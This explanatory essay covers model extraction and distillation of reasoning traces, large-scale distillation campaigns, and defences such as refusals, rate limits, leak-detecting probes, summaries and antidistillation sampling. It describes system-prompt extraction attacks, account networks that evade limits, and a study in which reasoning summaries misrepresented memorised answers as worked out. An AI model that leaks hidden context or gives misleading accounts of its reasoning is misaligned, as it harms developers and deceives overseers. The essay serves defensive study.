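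No published attack appears to have recovered a modern language model's parameters from ordinary text alone, with or without visible reasoning. The closest is *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), which recovered a small model's output layer, up to an unknown transformation, from its token choices. The attack relied on a control that adjusts token scores by precise amounts, not on anything the model wrote about itself.

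Models can, however, give partly accurate numerical accounts of how they make decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. One person always chose between flats, for example, and another between refrigerators. Each person's choices followed a linear rule with five random weights, which set how much attributes such as ceiling height and floor area mattered. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

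The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each feature. They compared the replies with weights estimated from the models' choices. A correlation of 1 would mean the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the estimated ones.

| Model | Before learning the choices | After learning the choices | After further training in accurate reporting |
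|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

These rules have the same form as the lender's model, so a gradient of the score behind each choice would give all five weights exactly. The verbal reports gave approximate weights. This is the closest that words have come to substituting for a gradient, although the reports were answers to direct questions rather than reasoning traces.

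The five weights summarise a decision and are not parameters of the network, and many different networks could follow the same rule. The reports may also not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that training could have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they then recalled. A competitor who wanted to imitate the choices might not care where an accurate report came from. They could also estimate the weights from the model's choices, as the researchers did, without asking for any explanation.

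## Copying a model's behaviour from its reasoning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher, until the student can do similar work. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission, and over how much a visible reasoning trace helps.

### What a student learns from a trace

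Distillation from text works as follows:

1. The person training the student puts a large set of questions to the teacher and keeps the replies.
2. Software calculates how probable the student finds each token of the teacher's reply.
3. It adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable.
4. It repeats this for every question, usually several times over.

The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

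loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gives to the first token of the teacher's reply, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token given the first, and so on. The loss would reach zero only if the student gave every token a probability of 1.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) includes a problem that shows why the reasoning steps matter. (Morris and Shmatikov also worked on output2prompt, with a different Zhang.) A platoon has two soldiers left over when divided into brigades of 7, and also when divided into brigades of 12. How many soldiers must join for both divisions to work exactly? The smallest number divisible by both 7 and 12 is 84, and the platoon is two more than a multiple of 84, so 82 soldiers must join.

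A student model trained only on the answer "82" could learn the wrong method. Multiplying the brigade sizes and subtracting the remainder also gives 82, but for brigades of 6 and 12 it gives 70, when 10 soldiers would be enough. If the trace includes the least common multiple, the student can learn the method that works in both cases.

The trace also breaks the work into small steps. To produce "82" immediately, the student has to do all the arithmetic before it writes anything. A student that has learned to write out the steps can use each one to work out the next, and will do the same with new problems.

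### Answers, summaries and full traces

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because R1 shows its full reasoning. They used 10,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The students were two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also used Qwen, without further training, to summarise R1's traces.

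The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved afterwards. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
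| Full traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Full traces gave the best result in every column. On JEEBench, they raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points, while answers alone lowered it by 6.7. The answers were often short worked solutions rather than bare numbers, so the traces helped even when the student already had an outline of the method. Summaries improved on answers alone by only one to three points.

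On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%. The researchers suspect that the style of reasoning suited mathematics better than code.

### Writing a trace to fit the answer

These results seem to favour hiding the trace. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a competitor could generate a substitute for a hidden one. They used an open model's readable traces to train an inversion model, which produces a detailed trace from a question, an answer and, if available, a summary. They then applied it to the target model's replies and trained student models on the synthetic traces.

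One target was R1, whose real traces could be compared with the synthetic ones. The table covers versions that had a summary to work from. The overlap score compares the tokens in the two texts regardless of order. Like BLEU, it is 100 for identical texts. The small model is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1.

| How the inversion model learned | Average length in tokens | Token overlap | BLEU |
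|---|---|---|---|
| No training, instructions only | 979 | 35.4 | 3.0 |
| From the small model's traces | 4,972 | 52.8 | 16.6 |
| From R1's own traces | 5,767 | 64.4 | 26.6 |

R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. The middle row is the most realistic, because a competitor who already had the target's traces would not need to invent any. Some of the overlap in that row comes from discussing the same problem, since even the untrained version scored 35.4. The small model may also have given the researchers an advantage, because DeepSeek had made it by distilling R1, so it probably already wrote much like the target.

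With these synthetic traces, Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench, an improvement about half as large as the one R1's real traces produced. Without summaries, the score was 29.7%, barely above the 28.3% Qwen scored with no further training. A summary can therefore help an inversion model even if it teaches a student little by itself.

### A model that hides its reasoning

The other target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns only answers and summaries. Collecting 10,000 replies cost $173.

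| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| The small model's real traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Synthetic traces, learned from the small model | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
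| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Synthetic traces, learned from R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

The paper emphasises that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on synthetic traces, against 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Llama scored 42.1% before any of this training, so much of that gap exists because training on summaries and answers made it worse. With the small model as the source, students gained between 0.2 and 6.2 points over their scores before training.

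The gains were larger when the inversion model had learned from R1, but R1's traces are public. A competitor could have trained on them directly and done as well with Qwen on JEEBench, and better with Llama on both tests. R1 was also about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so the students had little extra to learn. The researchers expect their method to be most useful when the target is much more capable than any model whose reasoning is public.

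With the R1-based version, going from 5,000 to 15,000 replies raised Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. Its JEEBench score was still far below the 85.1% scored by its teacher, GPT-5.4 mini.

The experiments show that a model can be imitated even when its trace is hidden, but not that anyone recovered the hidden reasoning. A BLEU score of 16.6 means most of the phrasing differed from R1's, and outsiders have no real trace from GPT-5.4 mini to compare with. In the platoon problem, the synthetic trace includes the false equation 84 + (84 − 2) = 82 but still reaches the right answer, which the inversion model had from the start.

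In some tests, training on the synthetic traces worked better than training on the originals. R1's real reasoning contains dead ends, which an inversion model given the answer tends to leave out. With R1 as both source and target, Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on synthetic traces, compared with 72.2% after training on real ones.

A synthetic trace also cannot reveal more about a hidden prompt than the visible material does, because the inversion model works only from the question, the answer and the summary. If the heating company's chatbot considered its boiler rule but left it out of both the answer and the summary, a synthetic trace would give no evidence that the rule exists.

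### Copying on a large scale

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described attempts to copy their models, with Anthropic giving the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

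In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September the figures were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
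|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

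These totals are counts of exchanges, so they do not show how many traces were stolen. For example, Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and found that most of them were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected.

Reasoning was a main target. Anthropic says Alibaba used traces from Claude to help train three generations of its Qwen models. In another case, a company sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which methods would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign to collect traces as training material.

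In a February memo to a US House committee, parts of which The News published, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain the outputs of American models for distillation. In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

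Google says researchers and private companies around the world have tried to copy its Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, IT Brief New Zealand reports.

### Pooling in practice

Theorists treat colluding users as a single user, which is almost literally true of many of these campaigns, since one company was behind thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February average fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic found the pattern by looking across accounts, which shared payment methods, had coordinated timing and sent many variations on the same request. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests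 with those of unrelated customers.

Other companies collected exchanges from real users who did not know they were contributing. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that relayed messages between users and the model. MiniMax resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect the exchanges.

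According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's replies, and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some of the conversations that Chinese companies passed to Claude contained users' private information, including names, email addresses and company data.

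This is the best evidence that outsiders combine replies from large numbers of accounts and users. Anthropic describes companies training their own models on the combined replies, but it does not describe anyone comparing replies to work out a system prompt or Claude's parameters.

### Who is making the accusations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a commercial interest in these claims. Many Chinese models are free to use, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* notes that distillation could therefore threaten American companies' business. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement weakens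 Anthropic's moral position but doesn't affect whether its counts are accurate.

The counts rest largely on data that only Anthropic holds, such as network addresses, payment details and request records. In February, Anthropic said that other companies had corroborated some of its attributions. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This support is not fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for the investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026). A Chinese specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The accused companies have less opportunity to examine the evidence than they would in a lawsuit.

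The replies have mostly come from people other than the accused companies. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations over Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and called the claims an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

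Some American companies also worry that the argument could lead to broad restrictions. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without authorisation. The signatories preferred specific legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying. They did not dispute Anthropic's counts, and they have business interests of their own.

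Even if the counts of exchanges are all correct, they do not measure how much of a student's ability came from the teacher, because the accused companies also train on other data and do their own research. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the copied material, as Zhang and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Is distillation a reconstruction attack?

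Distillation requires many traces, because even the best single trace would give the student model almost nothing to train on. Each trace is an example of a general skill, and distillation succeeds if the student can solve problems that were not in the collection. This differs from a reconstruction attack on census tables, where each answer narrows down the possible values of a stored record. Anthropic reports that distillation can improve a student's abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

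This is closer to the study of smoking and cancer, whose conclusion does not depend on any one participant. A student model would likewise still learn about least common multiples if any one trace were removed. It could also learn about them from a different teacher, as Qwen did about equally well from R1. The trained student has its own parameters, makes its own mistakes and may perform much worse than the teacher, so it does not contain a recovered copy of anything the developer stored.

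However, medical researchers want to publish the general finding and protect the individual records, while an AI developer's priorities are nearly the reverse. The developer may not care whether an outsider learns how its model solved one platoon problem, but it spent a great deal producing the general ability, which is what its customers pay for. The developer therefore needs to keep the behaviour itself secret, and functional recovery alone would expose it.

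The objection is strongest when the ability is hard to get elsewhere. If distillation were judged by the same standard as a privacy attack, only the improvement a competitor could not have achieved without the developer's model would count. For Qwen on JEEBench, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target, that improvement was 11.9 points when the alternative was the small model and zero when it was R1.

The second figure may understate what American developers contributed, because the US agencies allege that DeepSeek built R1 partly on synthetic data distilled from those developers' models. If so, some of what a competitor can learn from public traces originally came from hidden traces.

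The difference also affects which protections could work. Differential privacy, applied to a collection of traces, could hide what any single trace contained while still letting a student model learn most of the ability the developer wants to protect.

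## Limiting what repeated queries reveal

The managers of a statistical database can refuse dangerous questions, limit how many a user may ask, add noise to the answers, or cap the total privacy loss. An AI developer can try the same defenses, but each is harder to apply when the answers are text.

### Refusing requests

The simplest defence is a model that refuses to disclose its system prompt. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well four models with ordinary safety training refused. They paired each of 212 system prompts from a public collection with each of 44 known ways of asking for a prompt, for 9,328 pairings. For each pairing they collected one reply generated without randomness and 16 generated with it, and counted a leak if any reply disclosed the prompt's main contents, even in translation or in code. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked in 37.1% of the pairings,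 Llama 3.1 8B in 66.4% and two Qwen models in just under half.

A developer can also have its model refuse questions on a whole subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not answer certain cybersecurity questions. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), this reportedly stopped a rival company from using the model to improve its own model's hacking skills. The policy also denies answers to security professionals with honest reasons to ask. It would make little sense in mathematics, because a researcher who wants the steps of a proof and a competitor who wants training material may send the same request.

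Refusals can also reveal what they protect, as with the early query auditors. A language model cannot avoid this the way a simulatable auditor does, because it reads its whole prompt before refusing. Separate software that saw only the user's messages could decide whether to refuse without knowing the prompt, though it would probably turn away many harmless requests.

### Limiting the number of requests

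A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a set period. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends a rate limit for each source of requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests how much a query limit could help against recovery by search. With GPT-4o, a single reply without randomness leaked about 1,680 pairings. The 16 random replies exposed 1,780 more than that, a difference equal to slightly more than half of all the leaks. An attacker with only one attempt would therefore fail more often, but no usable limit prevents a leak that takes one request.

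Distillation takes far more requests, but spreading them across many accounts can get around a limit on each one. Suppose a developer allows each account 100 requests a day. One account would need about 274 years to collect 10 million replies, but a network of 20,000 accounts would need five days. Anthropic has reported a network of that size. The company calls such networks "hydra clusters" and says they spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. Closing accounts does not help for long. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* quotes the company as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place". A lower limit would slow the network down, but it would also stop ordinary businesses that send thousands of requests a day.

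SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* claims only that rate limits slow an attacker down, which gives the developer time to notice.

To detect a pooled campaign, the developer has to examine many requests together, as a query auditor does. Javaheri and colleagues call this a batch-level defence. They believe that current batch-level defences probably detect campaigns only in hindsight, and that every real-time defence checks one reply at a time. Detecting a campaign while it is happening is difficult because the requests come from many accounts in different places, and the software must work out which of them belong together. A database manager can avoid this problem by treating all users as one, but a developer who did so would have to cut off every customer once their combined requests looked suspicious.

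### Adding noise

A developer can make a chatbot's replies more random by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely.

*Antidistillation Sampling* measured how much this reduces the teacher model's accuracy. The researchers wanted reasoning traces so poor that training on them would make a student model worse. With temperature alone, they achieved this only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

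Noise works in a database because a small error can hide one person's record from an attacker while leaving totals accurate enough for a medical researcher. With a chatbot, customers and competitors both want good answers, so noise that makes the answers less useful to competitors also makes them less useful to customers.

Noise also does little to hide a system prompt. If the heating company's chatbot offers a free inspection to owners of a certain boiler, random variation in the wording will not conceal the offer. Where the evidence is weaker, as in the greeting example, a user can average the noise away by repeating the question. Diffix prevented this by keeping part of its noise the same when a user reworded a question. A developer could likewise return a stored reply when a question is repeated, but software has no equally exact way to tell that two English sentences ask the same thing.

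### Keeping a budget

A busy chatbot would soon exhaust the kind of fixed privacy budget used to protect a database. Suppose a developer let outsiders learn at most 100 bits about a system prompt, and each reply leaked 0.01 bits. The budget would last 10,000 replies. All customers would have to share that budget, because their replies depend on the same prompt and they can pool what they receive. A chatbot that sends 50,000 replies a day would use it up in less than five hours.

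The developer would then have to shut down the chatbot or change the secret. Changing it is easy if the secret is a password. If it is a rule about refunds, a rewritten prompt would contain the same rule in different words, so everything outsiders had learned about it would still be true.

The developer would also need to know the most that a reply could leak. Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates are unsuitable for this because their methods tend to underestimate leakage. Differential privacy gives an upper limit, but it suits private examples in a prompt much better than rules, because the model would have to nearly ignore the rules to protect them.

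### Filters and probes

Since models do not refuse reliably, developers can add an output filter, which compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if the two are too similar. The filter works even when the model fails to refuse, but a simple one misses a prompt that the model has translated into another language. A second language model can check the reply's meaning instead, but this is slower and more expensive.

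Dong and colleagues tried to predict a leak before the model had written anything. They recorded the model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise the states that preceded leaks:

probability of a leak = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the internal state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. About 128 examples were enough to train a fairly accurate probe.

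They measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lowering the threshold at which a probe flags a request catches more leaks but also flags more harmless requests, and the curve plots these two rates against each other across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen request that causes a leak scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on three open models when both the system prompts and the kinds of request were absent from training.

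The researchers then compared the probe with filters on 4,876 requests to one of the Qwen models. Of these, 1,026 caused leaks, all in translated or encoded form.

| Method | Leaks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, strict threshold | 45.1% | 100% |
| Word overlap, looser threshold | 65.9% | 92.4% |
| Second language model | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Probe | 89.1% | 91.0% |

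The probe offers the best balance, and it takes little compute because it doesn't need a finished reply. But leaks made up 21% of these requests, and they would be much rarer in a real service. Judging by these figures, the probe flagged about 2.3% of the requests that caused no leak. If 100 out of 100,000 requests caused a leak, the probe would catch 89 of them but also flag about 2,300 other requests, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The true percentage may be higher, because some of the test requests that caused no leak were failed attacks, which are probably easier to mistake for successful attacks than ordinary questions.

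Only a company with access to the model's internal states can run such a probe, so a business that uses a model through an API depends on the provider to do it. Dong and colleagues also focused on ready-made attacks and left attacks that develop over a long conversation for later work.

A probe of this kind is meant to detect requests that will make the model reveal its prompt. It would probably not flag a question about opening hours, even if the visible trace then mentioned the boiler rule. An output filter could check the trace as well as the answer, but it could miss a single reworded rule, which has little overlap with a long prompt. The usual defence is to hide the trace.

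### Summaries

A summary leaves out most of the trace's wording and can leave out passwords and personal data that the model copied into its reasoning. Summaries also seemed a reasonable defence against distillation. In the trace inversion experiments, student models gained little from summaries or from substitute traces written from them, unless the substitutes drew on R1's public traces.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that such experiments stop too early, because a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They trained Llama students with 3 billion parameters on either full traces or rough reconstructions based on summaries and answers. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on reconstructions did worse on difficult mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the gap had essentially disappeared, and both students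 did better than one that had skipped distillation. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

This is probably because distillation widens the range of problems that a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes those occasional successes reliable. A trace therefore only has to be good enough for the student to succeed occasionally.

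The experiments covered only mathematics and small student models, and on an easier set of problems the reconstructions sometimes made the student forget more than full traces did. A larger student with more to learn from its teacher might need better traces. Still, the result shows that summaries protect against copying much less than they appeared to. Javaheri and colleagues think summaries have some value because they can hide passwords and make copying harder.

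In 2026 Panfilov and colleagues showed that the encrypted reasoning Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned to customers could be recovered. The three providers then applied mitigations.

The same study found that summaries misrepresented the reasoning in a considerable number of cases, which customers could not have discovered for themselves. On one competition geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.8's summary described the model working through the triangles step by step. In the recovered reasoning, the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer, and only then tried to derive it. A customer who read only the summary would have thought the model had worked out an answer that it had apparently memorised. The researchers could not prove that the recovered text was exact, but its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens that the providers reported.

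### Spoiling traces for training

Another approach is to show the full trace but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* does this with noise that is aimed at the student:

1. The developer picks a small model to stand in for the student, because it does not know which model a competitor will train.
2. It makes a second copy of this stand-in and shifts the parameters slightly, in the direction that makes the copy worse at a task such as mathematics.
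3. Before the teacher picks each token, software compares how probable the two copies find every candidate.
4. The software raises the teacher's score for tokens that the worse copy favours, and the teacher picks from the adjusted scores.

At ordinary temperature, the adjusted score of a token is

log p(teacher) + λ × Δ

where Δ measures how much more probable the token is for the worse copy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60% chance and another a 40% chance, and Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the second word's chance rises to about 52%. Both words were plausible to begin with, so a reader might notice nothing, but a student that trains on many such choices should drift towards the worse copy.

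In the original tests, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems when training on its traces left a student worse off than no training at all. With plain temperature sampling, it solved only 20%. The stand-in and the student were different models, so the effect carried over between them.

Javaheri and colleagues then tested the method with reinforcement learning, using a smaller teacher and student. They applied it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solves 70% of problems would then solve 63%, 49% or about 10%. At the two lower strengths, the student did worse after distillation but caught up almost completely after reinforcement learning. At the highest strength the damage lasted, mainly because the student had learned from a very bad teacher. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss is probably more than a company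 would accept.

The teacher's accuracy also doesn't fully measure the harm to readers, because the final answer can be correct even when the trace is hard to follow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical text, nonsensical words and repetitive loops. A related method, Defensive Output Generation, made traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. People find such traces hard to follow, and a competitor can detect and discard them. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a trace that switches to another language after a question in English.

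Newer methods try to keep the trace readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* aims partly to make its traces hard to detect, and reports that they still harm student models. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished reasoning, so the teacher's answers do not suffer. Its tests included students with up to 32 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical of the whole approach. They argue that if a rewritten trace keeps enough information to help a reader, a competitor can use that information to reconstruct a useful trace. All the earlier studies they knew of had measured students before any reinforcement learning.

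None of these methods is designed to hide a system prompt, so a trace that is useless as training material can still contain the boiler rule in plain words.

### Keeping nothing secret in the prompt

A developer could instead write system prompts as if everyone will read them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and that no security measure should depend on hiding it. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, even if they never see the exact wording.

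In one of OWASP's examples, a bank writes a daily transfer limit of $5,000 into its chatbot's prompt. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer who learns about it may find a way to make the model exceed it. Ordinary bank software that rejects larger transfers would enforce the limit even if the customer knew it and the model approved the transfer. Passwords should likewise stay in systems that the model cannot read.

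The August 2026 edition goes further. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its new list of the main risks. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the list renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything the model can read but the user is not supposed to see. That includes documents the application looks up and descriptions of the tools the model can use. By SecureFlag's summary, the advice is to design applications as if outsiders can discover all of this context. A leak can range from trivial to critical, depending on what the developer put in it.

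Anthropic and xAI publish prompts for their large consumer products, which shows that the practice is workable. Publishing a prompt on the company's website leaves little to gain from extracting it.

The main objection is commercial. Dong and colleagues point to a thriving market for prompts and argue that good ones are valuable intellectual property. Anthropic can publish its prompt because its customers pay for the model. A small business that rents the same model as its rivals may have little besides its prompt to distinguish its product. OWASP's advice would protect its passwords but wouldn't stop a rival from copying months of work. Publishing the prompt would also give up any trade secret claim.

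One partial defense is to move valuable material out of the prompt. The heating company could keep its list of discontinued boilers in a database and have ordinary software check the model number of each customer's boiler. The prompt would tell the AI model to consult the software, so a trace about opening hours could not reveal the boiler rule. This works for rules that a programmer can state exactly, but not for a carefully developed tone of voice or way of explaining things, because the model has to read those instructions to follow them. These qualities show in every reply, though, so a rival may be able to imitate them without the prompt, and hiding it protects them less than its owner might hope.

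A developer can stop relying on a secret prompt, but no similar policy exists for a model's abilities, because selling access to a model necessarily shows customers what it can do.

### Who gets to see the reasoning

A developer that does not want to publish its traces can still show them to some people. Who sees them affects how much outsiders can collect and how well they can check what the model is doing.

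Showing raw traces to everyone preserves the most scrutiny. Panfilov and colleagues consider it the better policy on safety grounds alone, because a large and varied group of users would watch over the models instead of a few specialists. They suggest that developers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which are less worth copying. Outsiders could then study the previous generation in detail, but not the models most people use. Full publication could weaken scrutiny, however, if a developer began training its models to write traces that looked good in public.

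A narrower option is to show a trace only to the person it affects, such as a customer whose refund the chatbot refused. That customer knows the facts of the case and may be the person best placed to spot a mistake. But nobody who sees only one case can tell whether the model treats other customers better. Detecting unfair treatment requires traces from many people, and a collection large enough to reveal it might also reveal the system prompt or serve as training material. The restriction does not reliably protect the developer either. In the lender example, one applicant's explanation was enough to reveal the whole model, and one company can control thousands of accounts that all count as affected users. The developer would also have to remove other people's data from each trace.

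Vetted auditors can look for patterns without publishing the traces. The developer knows who they are and can bind them by contract, which largely removes the problem of pooled accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already tests some models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A developer might have been slower to report this about its own products.

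Under this arrangement, outsiders cannot check the auditors' work, because they can read the conclusions but not the traces behind them. A small team will also miss things that a doctor, a lawyer or an affected customer would recognise, and auditors who rely on a developer's permission may hesitate to criticise that developer.

Auditors also need the traces to exist. Panfilov and colleagues mention the option of deleting a model's reasoning after each reply without returning it to the customer. The reasoning couldn't be stolen later, but it also couldn't be used to find out what went wrong after an accident.
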